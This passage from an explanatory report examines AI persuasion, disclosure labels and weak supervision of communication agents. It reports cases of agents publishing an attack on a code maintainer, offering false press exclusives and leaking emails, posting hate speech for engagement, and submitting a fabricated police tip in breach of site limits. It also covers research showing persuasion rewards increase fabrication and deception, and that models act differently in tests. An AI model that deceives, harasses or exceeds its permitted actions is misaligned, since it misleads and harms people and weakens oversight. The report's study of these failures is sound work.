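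| What participants saw | Average change in opinion, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

Labelling the chatbot as AI made no meaningful difference to persuasion, but revealing its purpose cut persuasion by about half. This is the clearest experimental evidence here that being candid can reduce an operator's influence. All three groups used the same chatbot, so the extra information must have caused the drop. Participants who were told the purpose also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

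People might react less negatively to an honest operator. Participants learned that the chatbot had orders to conceal its goal, which would make almost anyone suspicious. A railway that openly presented an assistant as its advocate for a fare rise would not have given such an order. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the concealment order and the purpose together, so they can't separate the effects of the two.

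The failure of the plain label also has a simple explanation, since at least 98% of participants knew they were talking to AI even without a label. The r/changemyview users did not know, so they would have learned something new from a label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their result doesn't show whether labels are useful in social media feeds.

The study also partially replicated the earlier one, since a newer model again changed opinions substantially. However, its 12.6-point change cannot be compared with the earlier study's 10.6 points, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose 60 issues on which persuasion had worked relatively well and measured opinions before and after the conversation without comparing the change to that in a group that had no persuasive chat.

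Warnings about an AI's behaviour don't always reduce its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a flattering chatbot about a personal conflict. A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Banners warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered people's trust in it and their interest in returning by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But these warnings did not significantly reduce people's conviction that they were right or increase their willingness to make amends.

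The title of that study slightly overstates its result. Ibrahim and colleagues had set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth finding, but their margins of error are consistent with the warnings reducing people's sense of being right by as much as 0.2 standard deviations. A small benefit is still possible, though it would be much smaller than the halving that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found.

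One disclosure was more specific than the other. It quoted the actual instructions and named the policy that the chatbot would promote, so participants knew which arguments to distrust. The other warned of a general tendency, which people may doubt applies to them. People may also find it easier to resist an argument about public policy than praise for their own conduct.

Railway passengers would therefore learn more from a notice such as "This AI assistant argues for the new fares on behalf of the railway" than from the label "AI-generated". The notice could also make some of them leave before they read an argument. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could not measure this effect because their participants had to exchange at least two messages with the chatbot, while passengers can scroll past it.

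## Case reports of agents that published or replied on their own

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack of about 1,100 words on Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python plotting library. Shambaugh had rejected a code change the agent had proposed. The agent's operator later called the project a "social experiment" and reported supervising the agent very little.

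Case reports describe what agents did on real websites and to real people. They are harder to interpret than experiments because the people who know most about an incident were usually involved in it, and nobody can rerun the incident with a different goal to see what changes. The four cases below differ in how closely the agent's goal was related to getting attention.

### MJ Rathbun and the rejected code

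The fullest account is *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on Shambaugh's site, The Shamblog. He was the target of the attack, but he published the agent's activity data, the operator's statement and the evidence against his preferred explanation.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program that lets people operate an AI agent from their own computer. The operator, who came forward anonymously, said the agent's main job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. They had also told it to set up a blog and write often about its work, so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages. In effect, they saw its posts only once they were public.

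A file called SOUL.md set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, support free speech and not stand down when it was right. Its only two limits were not to be an "asshole" and not to leak private information, followed by the line "Everything else is fair game." The Shamblog points out that the file is tame, since it contains none of the elaborate tricks people usually need to get around a model's safety training and make it misbehave.

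The agent was active on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, for 59 hours without a long break, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours in. It had researched Shambaugh first, but he says its posts contained obvious factual errors. The agent then linked to the attack in a comment on the rejected change. When it told the operator that people were reacting badly, the operator replied, "you should act more professional". The agent published an apology before the 59 hours were over but left the attack online. The operator kept it running for six days after the attack and has not explained why.

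If the operator's account is true, nobody read the post before the agent published it. The agent had regularly given the operator a chance to step in by reporting comments on its code, but the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

The main dispute is over how autonomous the agent was. Shambaugh gives odds for three explanations.

| Explanation | Odds | Some of the evidence for it |
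|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without direction | 75% | Activity day and night, long posts in quick succession, a style typical of AI, the later apology |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | An anonymous operator whose statement nobody can verify, no private logs, the ability to send instructions at any time |
| A person wrote the attack and pretended to be an agent | 5% | No earlier attack of this kind, and an estimate that people produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for agents |

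These odds are one person's judgement. The 59-hour record is good evidence against the third explanation, since nobody works through three nights at regular intervals. It is much weaker evidence against the second, because an order to retaliate takes only seconds to type. The operator's denial doesn't settle the matter either. One line reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", almost certainly with a "not" missing. A commenter on Shambaugh's post also doubted that the agent had acted alone, because the attack's tone differed so much from the rest of the agent's blog.

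Even if the agent acted alone, it is unclear who made it so combative. SOUL.md included an invitation for the agent to rewrite the file as it learned, and the operator did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down were added. Some lines contain spelling mistakes that suggest a human author, while others look like AI writing. Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote several lines and the agent added to them. If so, a reviewer who approved the original file would not have seen the version the agent was using on the day of the attack.

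No account of the case mentions a target for readers or reactions. The operator asked the agent to "document engagement on GitHub", but this seems to mean its dealings with other programmers. Shambaugh interprets the attack as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. If he is right, the agent was trying to get past an obstacle to its programming goal. A railway's agent with similar instructions could attack a passenger who publicly contradicted it, even if the railway never measured likes.

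When the technology site Ars Technica covered the story, its senior AI reporter used an AI tool, and the article attributed invented quotations to Shambaugh. The reporter apologised, the publication admitted the error, and its statement received more than 1,300 comments. Shambaugh thinks accountability worked in this case, because readers knew whom to blame and the publication had a reputation to protect. Rathbun's operator remained anonymous and so risked much less.

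### Gaskell and the repeated exclusive

In March 2026, a Semafor reporter received a pitch from an account that identified itself as an AI agent. The agent, Gaskell, was promoting a technology networking event that seven agents were organising, with three people overseeing them. Gaskell ran on OpenClaw and used an Anthropic model.

Gaskell offered the Semafor reporter an "exclusive", a promise that no other outlet is getting the same story, but it had made the same offer to other reporters. When the reporter asked which journalists it had contacted, Gaskell refused to list them, saying "media lists are not something we share externally". But when the reporter asked for the raw logs of its actions, Gaskell sent the names and some of the emails. It also revealed that another agent in the team had lost its email access after placing a £1,426 catering order without approval.

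This agent did have a visibility goal, since its task was to get press coverage for an event. A false exclusive makes a pitch more attractive, so the case fits the fear that agents will be less honest to get attention. But Gaskell may simply have sent every journalist the same template without keeping track of what it had promised. Semafor doesn't mention any target or measure of success that would help to decide between these explanations. The leaked emails are a separate failure, because sending them did nothing to promote the event.

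Khubair Nazir, the 19-year-old student behind the project, blamed the small context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. He also said that the agents can't distinguish public from private conversation. A small context window could explain why Gaskell repeated the offer of an exclusive, since its earlier offers may no longer have been in view. It explains the leak less convincingly, because Gaskell had already refused to share the same names and gave them up when the reporter reworded the request. If the agent that wrote to outsiders had been unable to access its colleagues' records or its own earlier emails, it could not have revealed their contents, however the reporter worded the request.

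Semafor doesn't say whether anyone read the pitches before Gaskell sent them. A person who had to approve each one would probably have noticed when the word "exclusive" appeared a second time. The three people overseeing the project apparently expected to approve spending, but the catering agent was able to place its order anyway.

The evidence for this case is one short article by a journalist who was testing the agent. The article shows that an outsider could obtain private correspondence with a simple request, but not how Gaskell treated people who only wanted information about the event.

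### Grok and the instruction to be engaging

Users of X can tag Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it replies publicly from its own account. On 8 July 2025, it posted antisemitic replies, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had owned X since March, so one company controlled the model's training, its instructions and the platform it posted on.

xAI explained the incident in a series of posts on X on 12 July. An update to the code behind the Grok account had brought back a set of outdated instructions, which remained active for 16 hours. The company blamed three of them in particular. One told Grok to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third described it as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to disregard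 its core values in some cases in order to make a reply engaging. They also made it repeat hateful views that users had already expressed in the same thread.

The Grok case gives the most direct support of the four to the claim that engagement goals can override other values, because xAI named the goal as a cause. However, "keep it engaging" was an instruction about style. xAI did not say that Grok chose its replies based on predicted or actual reactions, as the rail agent does. The case therefore shows what can happen when an operator asks for engaging text, but gives little evidence about optimising a metric.

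The three instructions were also active at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the word "engaging" contributed. An instruction to match the tone of a hateful post could produce a hateful reply on its own. xAI said it identified the responsible lines by removing instructions and testing the results, which is the right method, but its explanation included no figures from those tests.

Other explanations have less to do with engagement. Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users and too eager to please. A few days before the incident, xAI had added a line to Grok's published instructions that encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It deleted the line on 8 July, but did not include it among the causes it gave four days later. An outside researcher would need the full instructions and the same version of the model to find out whether the line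 mattered.

xAI staff did not approve Grok's replies individually, and it posts too many for them to do so. On the day of the incident, the company said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts, so any earlier filter had evidently failed. Reviewing the software update would have been more practical. Testing the restored instructions on a few hundred hostile posts would have taken far less work than reading every reply, and might have revealed the problem before the public saw it. For the railway, too, reviewing changes to its agent's instructions would be more practical than reviewing every answer to passengers, because the changes are much less frequent.

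### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page contained no description of a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model left the optional name and contact fields blank.

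An Anthropic AI model sent police a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, though nobody had asked it to contact them. Its task was to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's description of the rules, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but did not forbid sending forms in general. Whoever wrote the rules had considered several ways an agent could do damage on a website, but apparently not that it could make a false statement to the people who run the site.

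The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and only then stopped the testing process that had produced it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Anthropic told the police on 7 October and two days later published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on this and other incidents. The police had not known about the tip until the company told them, and they called the delay "unacceptable", according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

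A person could have intervened before the model submitted the form, or checked soon afterwards what it had sent. Anthropic had a record of the submission all along, but nobody acted on it for more than two months. A human on the loop can stop an agent only if they notice what it is doing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that the company has since added another validation step to such tests.

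Anthropic and the police agree on the main events but disagree about how serious they were. Anthropic says the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact. Based on the transcript, it believes the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it says further analysis could change this view. The police object that the model presented invented information as if it came from a person who knew something about a homicide. Both descriptions could be accurate, since Anthropic is describing the model's reasoning and the police are describing what an investigator would have read. Either way, the tip was fabricated, because nothing on the page supported it.

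The lack of harm was also partly luck. The police have not explained why the tip went to spam, so there is no way to know whether a slightly different tip would have reached a detective.

Anthropic attributes most of the incidents in its report to "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. The police tip doesn't fit this description well, because the model broke no explicit rule about forms. But an explicit rule might not have prevented the tip. In another evaluation, the same model was told to stop before the final submission and still submitted several forms, because it expected one more confirmation page. A software block on submissions would not have depended on the model understanding the page.

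Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. In tests on the reported cases, new safeguards blocked every one, according to Search Engine Journal. That is encouraging, but the company already knew what those cases looked like, and the next incident may be different.

### Engagement goals and weak supervision

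The four cases support the first claim, that agents sacrifice honesty for attention, to very different degrees.

| Case | Goal related to attention | How the case came to light |
|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | None reported, although it had to blog often | The target wrote about it |
| Gaskell | Press coverage for an event | A journalist tested the agent |
| Grok | An instruction to write engaging replies | Users saw the replies on X |
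| Police tip | None | Anthropic found the submission |

Only Grok was explicitly instructed to be engaging, and only Gaskell had a clear visibility goal. Rathbun and Claude Haiku 4.5 caused trouble while working on programming and testing tasks, so their cases are evidence about weak supervision rather than engagement-seeking. They show that removing an engagement target would not make an agent safe to leave unsupervised.

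Supervision failed in some way in all four cases, but that doesn't prove a reviewer would have prevented the harm. Rathbun's operator might have approved the attack, given how little concern they showed afterwards. In the Zurich experiment on Reddit, human review did not stop the invented identities. A reviewer helps only if they notice the problem and are willing to stop the message, which depends partly on when in the process they review it.

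None of the cases shows that the goal was the sole cause. To test this for Rathbun, a researcher could give 100 agents the original personality file and another 100 a polite one, reject code from all of them, and count the attacks from each group. The researcher could not repeat the case exactly, because the operator switched between models and nobody has published a complete record of which model wrote the post.

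### Why incidents don't give a rate

A single well-documented case is enough to disprove the claim that agents never do something. Grok's replies show that a deployed agent can publish hate speech despite its developer's stated values, and no later run of good behaviour can change that. To say how often such things happen, researchers also need to know how many messages agents publish and how many of the harmful ones come to light. In a simple form,

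*R* = *N* × *p* × *d*

where *R* is the expected number of reported incidents, *N* is the number of messages, *p* is the probability that a message is harmful and *d* is the probability that a harmful message becomes publicly known.

At 400 answers a day, the rail agent publishes 146,000 a year. Suppose newspapers report one harmful answer in a year. If every harmful answer becomes known, the best estimate of the rate is one in 146,000. If only one in a hundred becomes known, there were probably about 100 harmful answers, a rate of one in 1,460. The newspaper report would look the same either way. For the four real cases, neither *N* nor *d* is known.

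Some errors are also much more likely to be discovered than others. Rathbun attacked Shambaugh, who already knew that it was an AI agent, understood how such agents work and had time to publish a reply the same day. He warned that the next thousand targets would not be as well prepared. Gaskell happened to write to a technology journalist. A passenger who gets a wrong answer about compensation may never find out, and a newspaper would be unlikely to report it anyway. Published cases therefore probably include too few ordinary errors and too many strange or dramatic ones.

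An incident rate is useful only if it is calculated from cases where the incident could have happened. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for a different problem, in which models in cybersecurity tests reached the open internet and in some cases attacked real systems. The search found four cases, or about one in 120 million transcripts. That rate is not very informative, because all four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, where a faulty setup had connected the models to the internet. Most of the other transcripts presumably offered no such opportunity. A more useful figure would be the share of wrongly connected tests in which a model did damage. The number of incidents also depends on whether repeated attacks are counted separately, since Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company's website in four runs.

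A rate measured in tests may not apply to ordinary use either. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was meant to measure had a large effect, in opposite directions depending on whether that information was right or wrong. For these models, failures in tests would overstate failures in real use, though other models or tasks could show the reverse. The police tip came from a testing process, so it can't show how often Claude Haiku 4.5 would send a false report while working for a customer.

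An operator can estimate its agent's error rate by checking a random sample of messages instead of waiting for complaints. Suppose the railway checks 1,000 answers and finds no fabrications. If the true rate were 0.3%, the chance of finding none would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the railway could be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3%. But at 400 answers a day, a rate just under 0.3% would still mean about one fabrication a day.

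## Surveys of communication professionals

The railway could check 1,000 answers to learn how often its agent fabricates information, but someone would need time to do it. In surveys, communication professionals report that they are short of time and that their organisations often have nobody clearly responsible for AI governance. Most of the surveys' sponsors have a stake in the results because they represent the profession or sell it software.

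### The PRSA and Baylor panel

The Public Relations Society of America (PRSA) and Baylor University asked senior practitioners about the ethical risks of AI. PRSA published the results in September 2026 in the article *Ethically Navigating the Waves of AI Integration*. Marlene Neill, a member of PRSA's ethics board, wrote the article, according to PRSA's *Ethics in the Age of AI* (2026).

The researchers used the Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s and suits questions that lack direct evidence. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* (MacFarlane and Zierhut, 2025) explains how it works. Experts fill in a questionnaire without knowing who else is on the panel, so nobody defers to a famous or forceful colleague. The researchers send a summary of the answers back with the next round of questions, and panel members can change their minds without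 embarrassment. At the end, the researchers report the group's view and how closely its members agree.

Suppose a panel rates lack of time as a barrier on a scale from 1 to 7. A median of 6 would show agreement if nearly all ratings were between 5 and 7, but if they ranged from 1 to 7, some experts would hardly consider it a barrier. Several of the studies that MacFarlane and Zierhut list accept an item only when more than 70% or 80% of the panel supports it.

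In the PRSA and Baylor study, 33 practitioners completed the first round and 26 of them completed the second. They averaged 22 years' experience in public relations. PRSA calls them advanced adopters of AI, but they rated their own experience with it at 3.16 on a scale from 1 (expert) to 7 (novice), not far from the midpoint.

Survey participants mainly named financial pressure, lack of time and pressure for efficiency as limits on ethical decision-making when they use AI. One participant wrote that when leaders put efficiency before quality, practitioners "may feel discouraged from slowing down" to question what the AI has produced. If that is common, a human reviewer may approve a doubtful message to avoid displeasing a manager by delaying it.

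The article doesn't say how many of the 26 panelists named each barrier and gives no measure of agreement, so lack of time could have come from 25 of them or only ten. The researchers also asked specifically about barriers, so the answers can't show how often practitioners make sound decisions without meeting any. The panel's size is less of a problem, since panels in the studies that MacFarlane and Zierhut list range from 17 to 115 people, although the International Public Relations Association (IPRA) recruited 79 practitioners for its own Delphi study of AI in 2024.

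Larger surveys also find signs of pressure. Muck Rack's *State of PR* survey, which PRSA's *Long Hours, Fewer Reporter Responses, AI Optimization* (2026) summarised in July, found that 66% of PR professionals rated their work stress as high and 55% had worked more than 40 hours in the previous week. Forty hours is a low threshold for a full-time job, and neither figure shows whether AI has made the work easier or harder. In another survey of the profession, by the PR software company Cision, 53% named slow approvals as one thing that keeps teams from being agile, so some of the pressure falls directly on the review of work.

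Few of these questions concerned visibility targets, but in the July survey, 73% of respondents considered it at least somewhat important to make their content easy for AI systems to find and cite. A quarter of those who tracked their success at this counted how often AI answers mentioned their brand. Mentions are a proxy metric, and the survey included no question about whether anyone had exaggerated to get more of them.

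### Who governs AI use

Neill's article supports its account of weak governance with three figures from the Global Alliance for Public Relations and Communication Management, an international body of professional associations. According to the article, 39.4% of organisations have guidelines for responsible AI use, 38% have none, and 57.5% of managers have no role in AI governance. The Global Alliance's original report, *Reimagining Tomorrow* (2025), supports only the first figure as stated. The report is based on 473 responses from February to April 2025, nearly a third of them from Africa.

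In a separate question about how organisations manage AI, 38.3% of respondents answered that no constraints or restrictions were in place. The share without a guideline, policy or framework was much higher, at 60.6%. A majority of respondents (57.5%) said that their PR and communication team was not involved in the organisation's formal AI governance structure. The sample ranged from entry-level staff to chief executives, so not all respondents were managers.

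The 2025 report also misuses the last figure. One table gives 57.5% as the share of teams not involved in AI governance, but in the next table the same figure is labeled "current involvement". Based on this and similar errors, the report concludes that teams already do more of this work than its importance justifies, which the data don't support.

The Global Alliance's *Reimagining Tomorrow 2026* (2026) repeated the survey in April and May 2026 and received 536 responses.

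| Answer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation has a responsible AI guideline, policy or framework | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| No constraints or restrictions on AI use | 38.3% | 31.0% |
| Communication team not involved in the AI governance structure | 57.5% | 52.6% |
| Communication team not involved in responsible AI guidelines | 58.6% | 42.7% |

All four figures improved. A change in where respondents live does not explain the rise in the share reporting a framework. In 2026 that share differed widely by region, with 87.5% in Australia and New Zealand and 25.8% in Africa, but with the regional mix of 2025 the overall figure would have been about 50%, higher than the published 47.0%. Other differences in who chose to answer may have played a part. Many frameworks are new. Only 19.0% had been in place for more than 18 months and were under active review, and about 14% covered agents.

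In 2026, the Global Alliance also asked who holds primary responsibility for ethical and responsible AI. The most common answer was the IT or technology department, at 25.6%, followed by nobody at 20.3% and the chief executive or other top executives at 17.8%. Another 8.5% didn't know. If nobody at the railway held this responsibility and its agent published a false reason for a delay, the railway might have to decide who was responsible while passengers were already complaining.

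Only 10.4% said the communication function had primary responsibility. But when asked what prevented their team from having more influence, 18.5% said nothing did because they were actively leading AI governance. In a third question, 8.6% said their team led on the governance structure. Differences in question wording alone may explain much of this spread. The Global Alliance has a stake in these results because it argues that communication professionals should lead on responsible AI.

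In the survey, 65.0% of respondents said their communication team had no part in overseeing AI agents. But fewer than a third worked in organisations that were using or testing agents, so many of these teams may have had nothing to oversee. A percentage covering only organisations with agents would be more useful.

Disclosure is also patchy. A quarter of respondents (25.4%) said their organisation used AI without telling anyone, and only 26.8% said it told clients, customers or the public. The question concerned AI use in general, so even organisations that disclose their use may not label individual messages.

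### How many use agents

Muck Rack (2026) surveyed 564 PR professionals in December 2025, mostly by email. It found that 76% used generative AI and that 12% of those users (roughly 51 people, or 9% of the whole sample) also used agents. The University of Minnesota's *Attitudes towards AI in public relations and the general public* (2026) reports that a further 59% had heard of agents but didn't use them, which brings awareness to 71%. Generative AI use was slightly higher in the July survey, at 80%.

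The Global Alliance's 2026 survey found much higher figures for agents, with 13.1% of respondents saying their organisation already used them and 17.8% saying it was piloting them, a total of 30.9%. The surveys don't necessarily conflict, because Muck Rack asked individuals about their own use while the Global Alliance asked about the whole organisation. A press officer who doesn't use agents but whose company runs one in its IT department would count in the Global Alliance's survey but not in Muck Rack's. The Global Alliance's survey was also four months later and covered more of the world. Neither result shows how many agents can publish without approval.

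Muck Rack also found that 90% of respondents would be more comfortable with agents if human approval were required. People who would remain very uncomfortable could still agree with that, and most respondents had never used an agent. The result also suits Muck Rack, whose own pitching agent sends nothing without approval. Taken with Cision's finding about slow approvals, it suggests that practitioners want approval as a safeguard on agents but resent the delays it causes in their daily work. If the railway required staff to approve every reply, the rule could be popular at first but become a nuisance by the first major disruption.

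### Reported benefits

Practitioners are mostly positive about AI. In Muck Rack's December survey, 82% said it improved the quality of their work and 93% said it helped them work faster, according to Sword and the Script's *State of PR statistics*. In the Global Alliance's 2026 survey, 68.4% named faster content creation among the greatest opportunities and 44.7% named better content, but only 11.7% chose agents that handle multi-step tasks on their own.

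These benefits could reduce the pressure that the PRSA and Baylor panel described. If AI halves the time it takes to write a draft, a press officer can spend the time saved on checking it. But an employer could also ask for twice as many drafts. The surveys don't show which happens more often.

Sword and the Script also reports that 98% of Muck Rack's respondents edit AI-generated text. That is encouraging, but an edit may be as small as fixing a comma, and edited text can still contain factual errors, such as a wrong departure time. The 82% who see better quality were judging their own work and may have been thinking more about style than accuracy.

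Self-assessment of ethics skills is also a problem. The share of the Global Alliance's respondents who felt very confident in evaluating the ethical implications of AI rose from 26.2% to 38.8% in a year. But the senior practitioners on the PRSA and Baylor panel ranked critical thinking first among the ethics skills the industry lacks. They may have been harsher because they were judging other people.

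### Agencies

The Arthur W. Page Center at Pennsylvania State University, which promotes integrity in public communication, funded a study of PR agencies by two academics and a partner in a PR firm. The researchers held focus groups at five companies and surveyed communication professionals across the United States, according to Simmons University's *Ifill Dean and Collaborators Research AI within PR*. In *AI is here, but a Page Center study finds that PR leaders*, Kim, Kothari and Werner report that 76.9% of practitioners used AI most or all of the time, mainly for operational tasks and efficiency. They don't give the number of respondents.

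Participants mostly used AI for first drafts, research and summaries, and thought it was weak on local context and specialised facts. A rail agent needs both, for example to tell passengers that the replacement bus leaves from the other side of the station. Agencies tended to discuss the ethics of AI with clients only after the clients raised the subject.

The gap between ranks inside agencies may matter more for human review. Among top executives, 71.5% said they discussed the company's use of AI with clients, compared with 40.8% at lower levels. Kothari told Simmons University that familiarity with AI was highest among senior leaders and much lower among managers and supervisors, who are closest to the daily work. If an agency ran the railway's agent, those managers would probably check its replies. Executives may also be more willing to claim they understand AI, so the true gap in knowledge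 could be smaller.

### Journalists who receive the pitches

Cision's *2026 State of the Media Report* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,899 journalists in 19 markets, conducted in January and February. Cision recruited them through its own media databases, so PR professionals already contact the journalists in the sample. Abramo's *Journalists using AI to save time but don’t want AI-generated pitches* (2026), written for Cision, reports that 53% opposed receiving AI-generated pitches or press releases, 25% were neutral and 21% were in favour. Cision's *PR Emerges as the Primary Source for Journalists in High-Pressure Newsrooms* (2026) attributes the opposition to concerns about accuracy and personalisation.

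"AI-generated" could mean anything from a pitch that an agent wrote and sent by itself to one that a press officer drafted with AI and then rewrote. Journalists who object to fully automated pitches may not mind AI-assisted ones, especially as only 21% of journalists avoid generative AI in their own work. Their stated opposition also doesn't show how they treat a good pitch when they can't tell who wrote it.

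Journalists care more about whether a pitch is relevant than about who or what wrote it. Irrelevance was the most common reason for rejecting a pitch, at 82%, and 72% of journalists considered at most a quarter of the pitches they received relevant. In Muck Rack's July survey, 71% of PR professionals complained of low response rates. An agent could help by reading a reporter's recent work before writing, or make things worse by sending ten times as many pitches. A target for the number of pitches sent would encourage sending more of them.

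### From perceived pressure to published messages

Surveys are a reasonable way to find out whether people feel rushed, but a poor way to find out how rushing affects their messages. Suppose the railway's press officers all report severe time pressure. Their messages may contain more errors because of that pressure, or because the delay data are wrong. They may also contain no more errors than before, because the staff have dropped the company newsletter to protect the time for checking. The press officers could give the same survey answers in all three cases. They also have a reason to blame time pressure for errors, since being too busy is less embarrassing than being careless.

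A Delphi panel has the same problem. Anonymity and repeated rounds make it easier for experts to disagree with one another, but they add no observations of published messages. If all the panelists share a mistaken belief, another round may only make their agreement look stronger.

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimated from the texts themselves how much AI had altered press releases on Newswire, PRWeb and PRNewswire, and found a sharp rise from early 2023. This approach is more direct than a survey because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or candour. But AI-modified releases can still be accurate, and readers can't tell from the texts how much time the writers had.

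To measure the effect of pressure, the railway could have fact-checkers compare replies from busy and quiet weeks without knowing which were which. If 3% were wrong in busy weeks and 1% in quiet ones, then at 400 replies a day, busy weeks would have eight more wrong answers a day. But pressure might not be the cause, because busy weeks are often weeks of disruption, when passengers ask harder questions. A fairer test would be to give staff the same drafts and randomly vary how long they have to check them.

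## Tests of value constraints in training and instructions

Reviewers who are short of time would have less to catch if the agent wrote fewer false statements. The railway can try to reduce them by writing rules into the agent's instructions, such as never guessing at the cause of a delay, or by running software that compares each answer with the delay data before publication. If it trains its own model, it can start with examples of honest answers, or lower the reward when an answer breaks a rule. Before the railway does any of this, the company that made the model has already trained it to follow the company's own rules.

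Instructions are the easiest of these constraints to apply, but they are also easy to override. El and Zou told their models to stay faithful to the facts, but training for approval still increased fabrication in most comparisons. A team from Microsoft Research and Princeton University has since compared instructions with stronger safeguards in a single experiment.

### A prosecutor rewarded for persuasion

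Wei and colleagues built their experiment from 1,221 trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. One language model plays the prosecutor and receives a fixed list of evidence. Another plays a juror who can't see the list. The prosecutor makes three arguments, and after each one the juror gives a probability that the defendant is guilty. Because the evidence is fixed, the researchers can check whether the prosecutor has made something up, which is much harder in an open debate.

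The prosecutors were two small Qwen models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. They learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score was

*r* = *μ*₃ − *μ*₀ + 0.1*f*

where *μ*₀ is the juror's belief in guilt at the start, *μ*₃ is the belief after the third argument and *f* is a small bonus for using the right format. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the arguments are true. A "stubborn" juror started at 0.1, so the most a prosecutor could gain was 0.9.

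After 100 training steps, the average shift in the stubborn juror's belief had risen from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. Almost all of the smaller model's games against the stubborn juror contained at least one fabrication, compared with 73% of games against a neutral juror who started at 0.5. In a case about two men accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes, the trained prosecutor cited made-up surveillance video from a public house.

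The prosecutor's instructions said "Be honest about what you present", so this is another case in which asking for honesty did not prevent fabrication. However, the juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so it had little reason to doubt even a surveillance video from the Victorian era. Fabrication therefore probably worked better than it would with a real audience.

Wei and colleagues' analysis of 8,800 games supports this interpretation. After adjusting for the model, the instructions and the strength of each case, they found that false information was among the strategies most strongly associated with a larger shift in belief. Hackenburg and colleagues found no such link among real people. Logical arguments also worked well on the simulated juror, but the reward didn't distinguish them from made-up claims.

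The fabrication carried over to situations outside the training. When the larger model played a seller inviting a buyer to view a house, or a nutritionist advising a patient, it made more than twice as many fabrications as before the training.

### Deception and hallucination

Wei and colleagues call a model's false statement deception if the model would identify it as false when asked, and hallucination if it would not. Better fact-checking skills could help with hallucination but might do nothing about deception.

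To separate the two, the researchers collected 100 fabricated claims from each model at the start, middle and end of training. They then asked all three versions of the model whether each claim about the case was true. In one form of the test, the model saw only the case and the evidence. In the other, it also saw the conversation up to where the claim appeared, and a judge interrupted to demand a truthful answer.

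Training made the fabrications more blatant, so those from late in training were easier to identify, whichever version of the model did the checking. But training also made the model worse at spotting them, and later versions made more mistakes on the same claims. Models also made more mistakes when they saw the conversation and had to answer as the prosecutor. Wei and colleagues conclude that the fabrications came from both deception and hallucination.

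An answer the model gives afterwards is only indirect evidence of what happened inside it while it was writing. An invented departure time misleads a passenger equally, whatever happened inside the model.

### Which safeguards worked

Wei and colleagues sorted persuasion into 42 strategies and classed 11 of them as misaligned. Some of these distort the facts, such as giving false information or misrepresenting something, and others are coercive, such as making threats or telling the juror what probability to report. The other 31 count as acceptable, though they include creating time pressure or a sense of shortage and using cues that often work unconsciously. A model that avoided all 11 could therefore still behave in ways many people would call manipulative.

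The mildest safeguard was a longer set of instructions that defined all 42 strategies and prohibited the 11 misaligned ones. The next also trained the prosecutor on honest examples. To produce these, the researchers set aside 200 trials and had either the prosecutor model itself or GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, argue them repeatedly. They kept 614 games that contained no misaligned strategy. The table shows how much each safeguard reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game before the prosecutor received any reward for persuasion.

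| Safeguard | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Detailed rules and the model's own honest examples | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Detailed rules and honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini | −45.1% | −16.4% |

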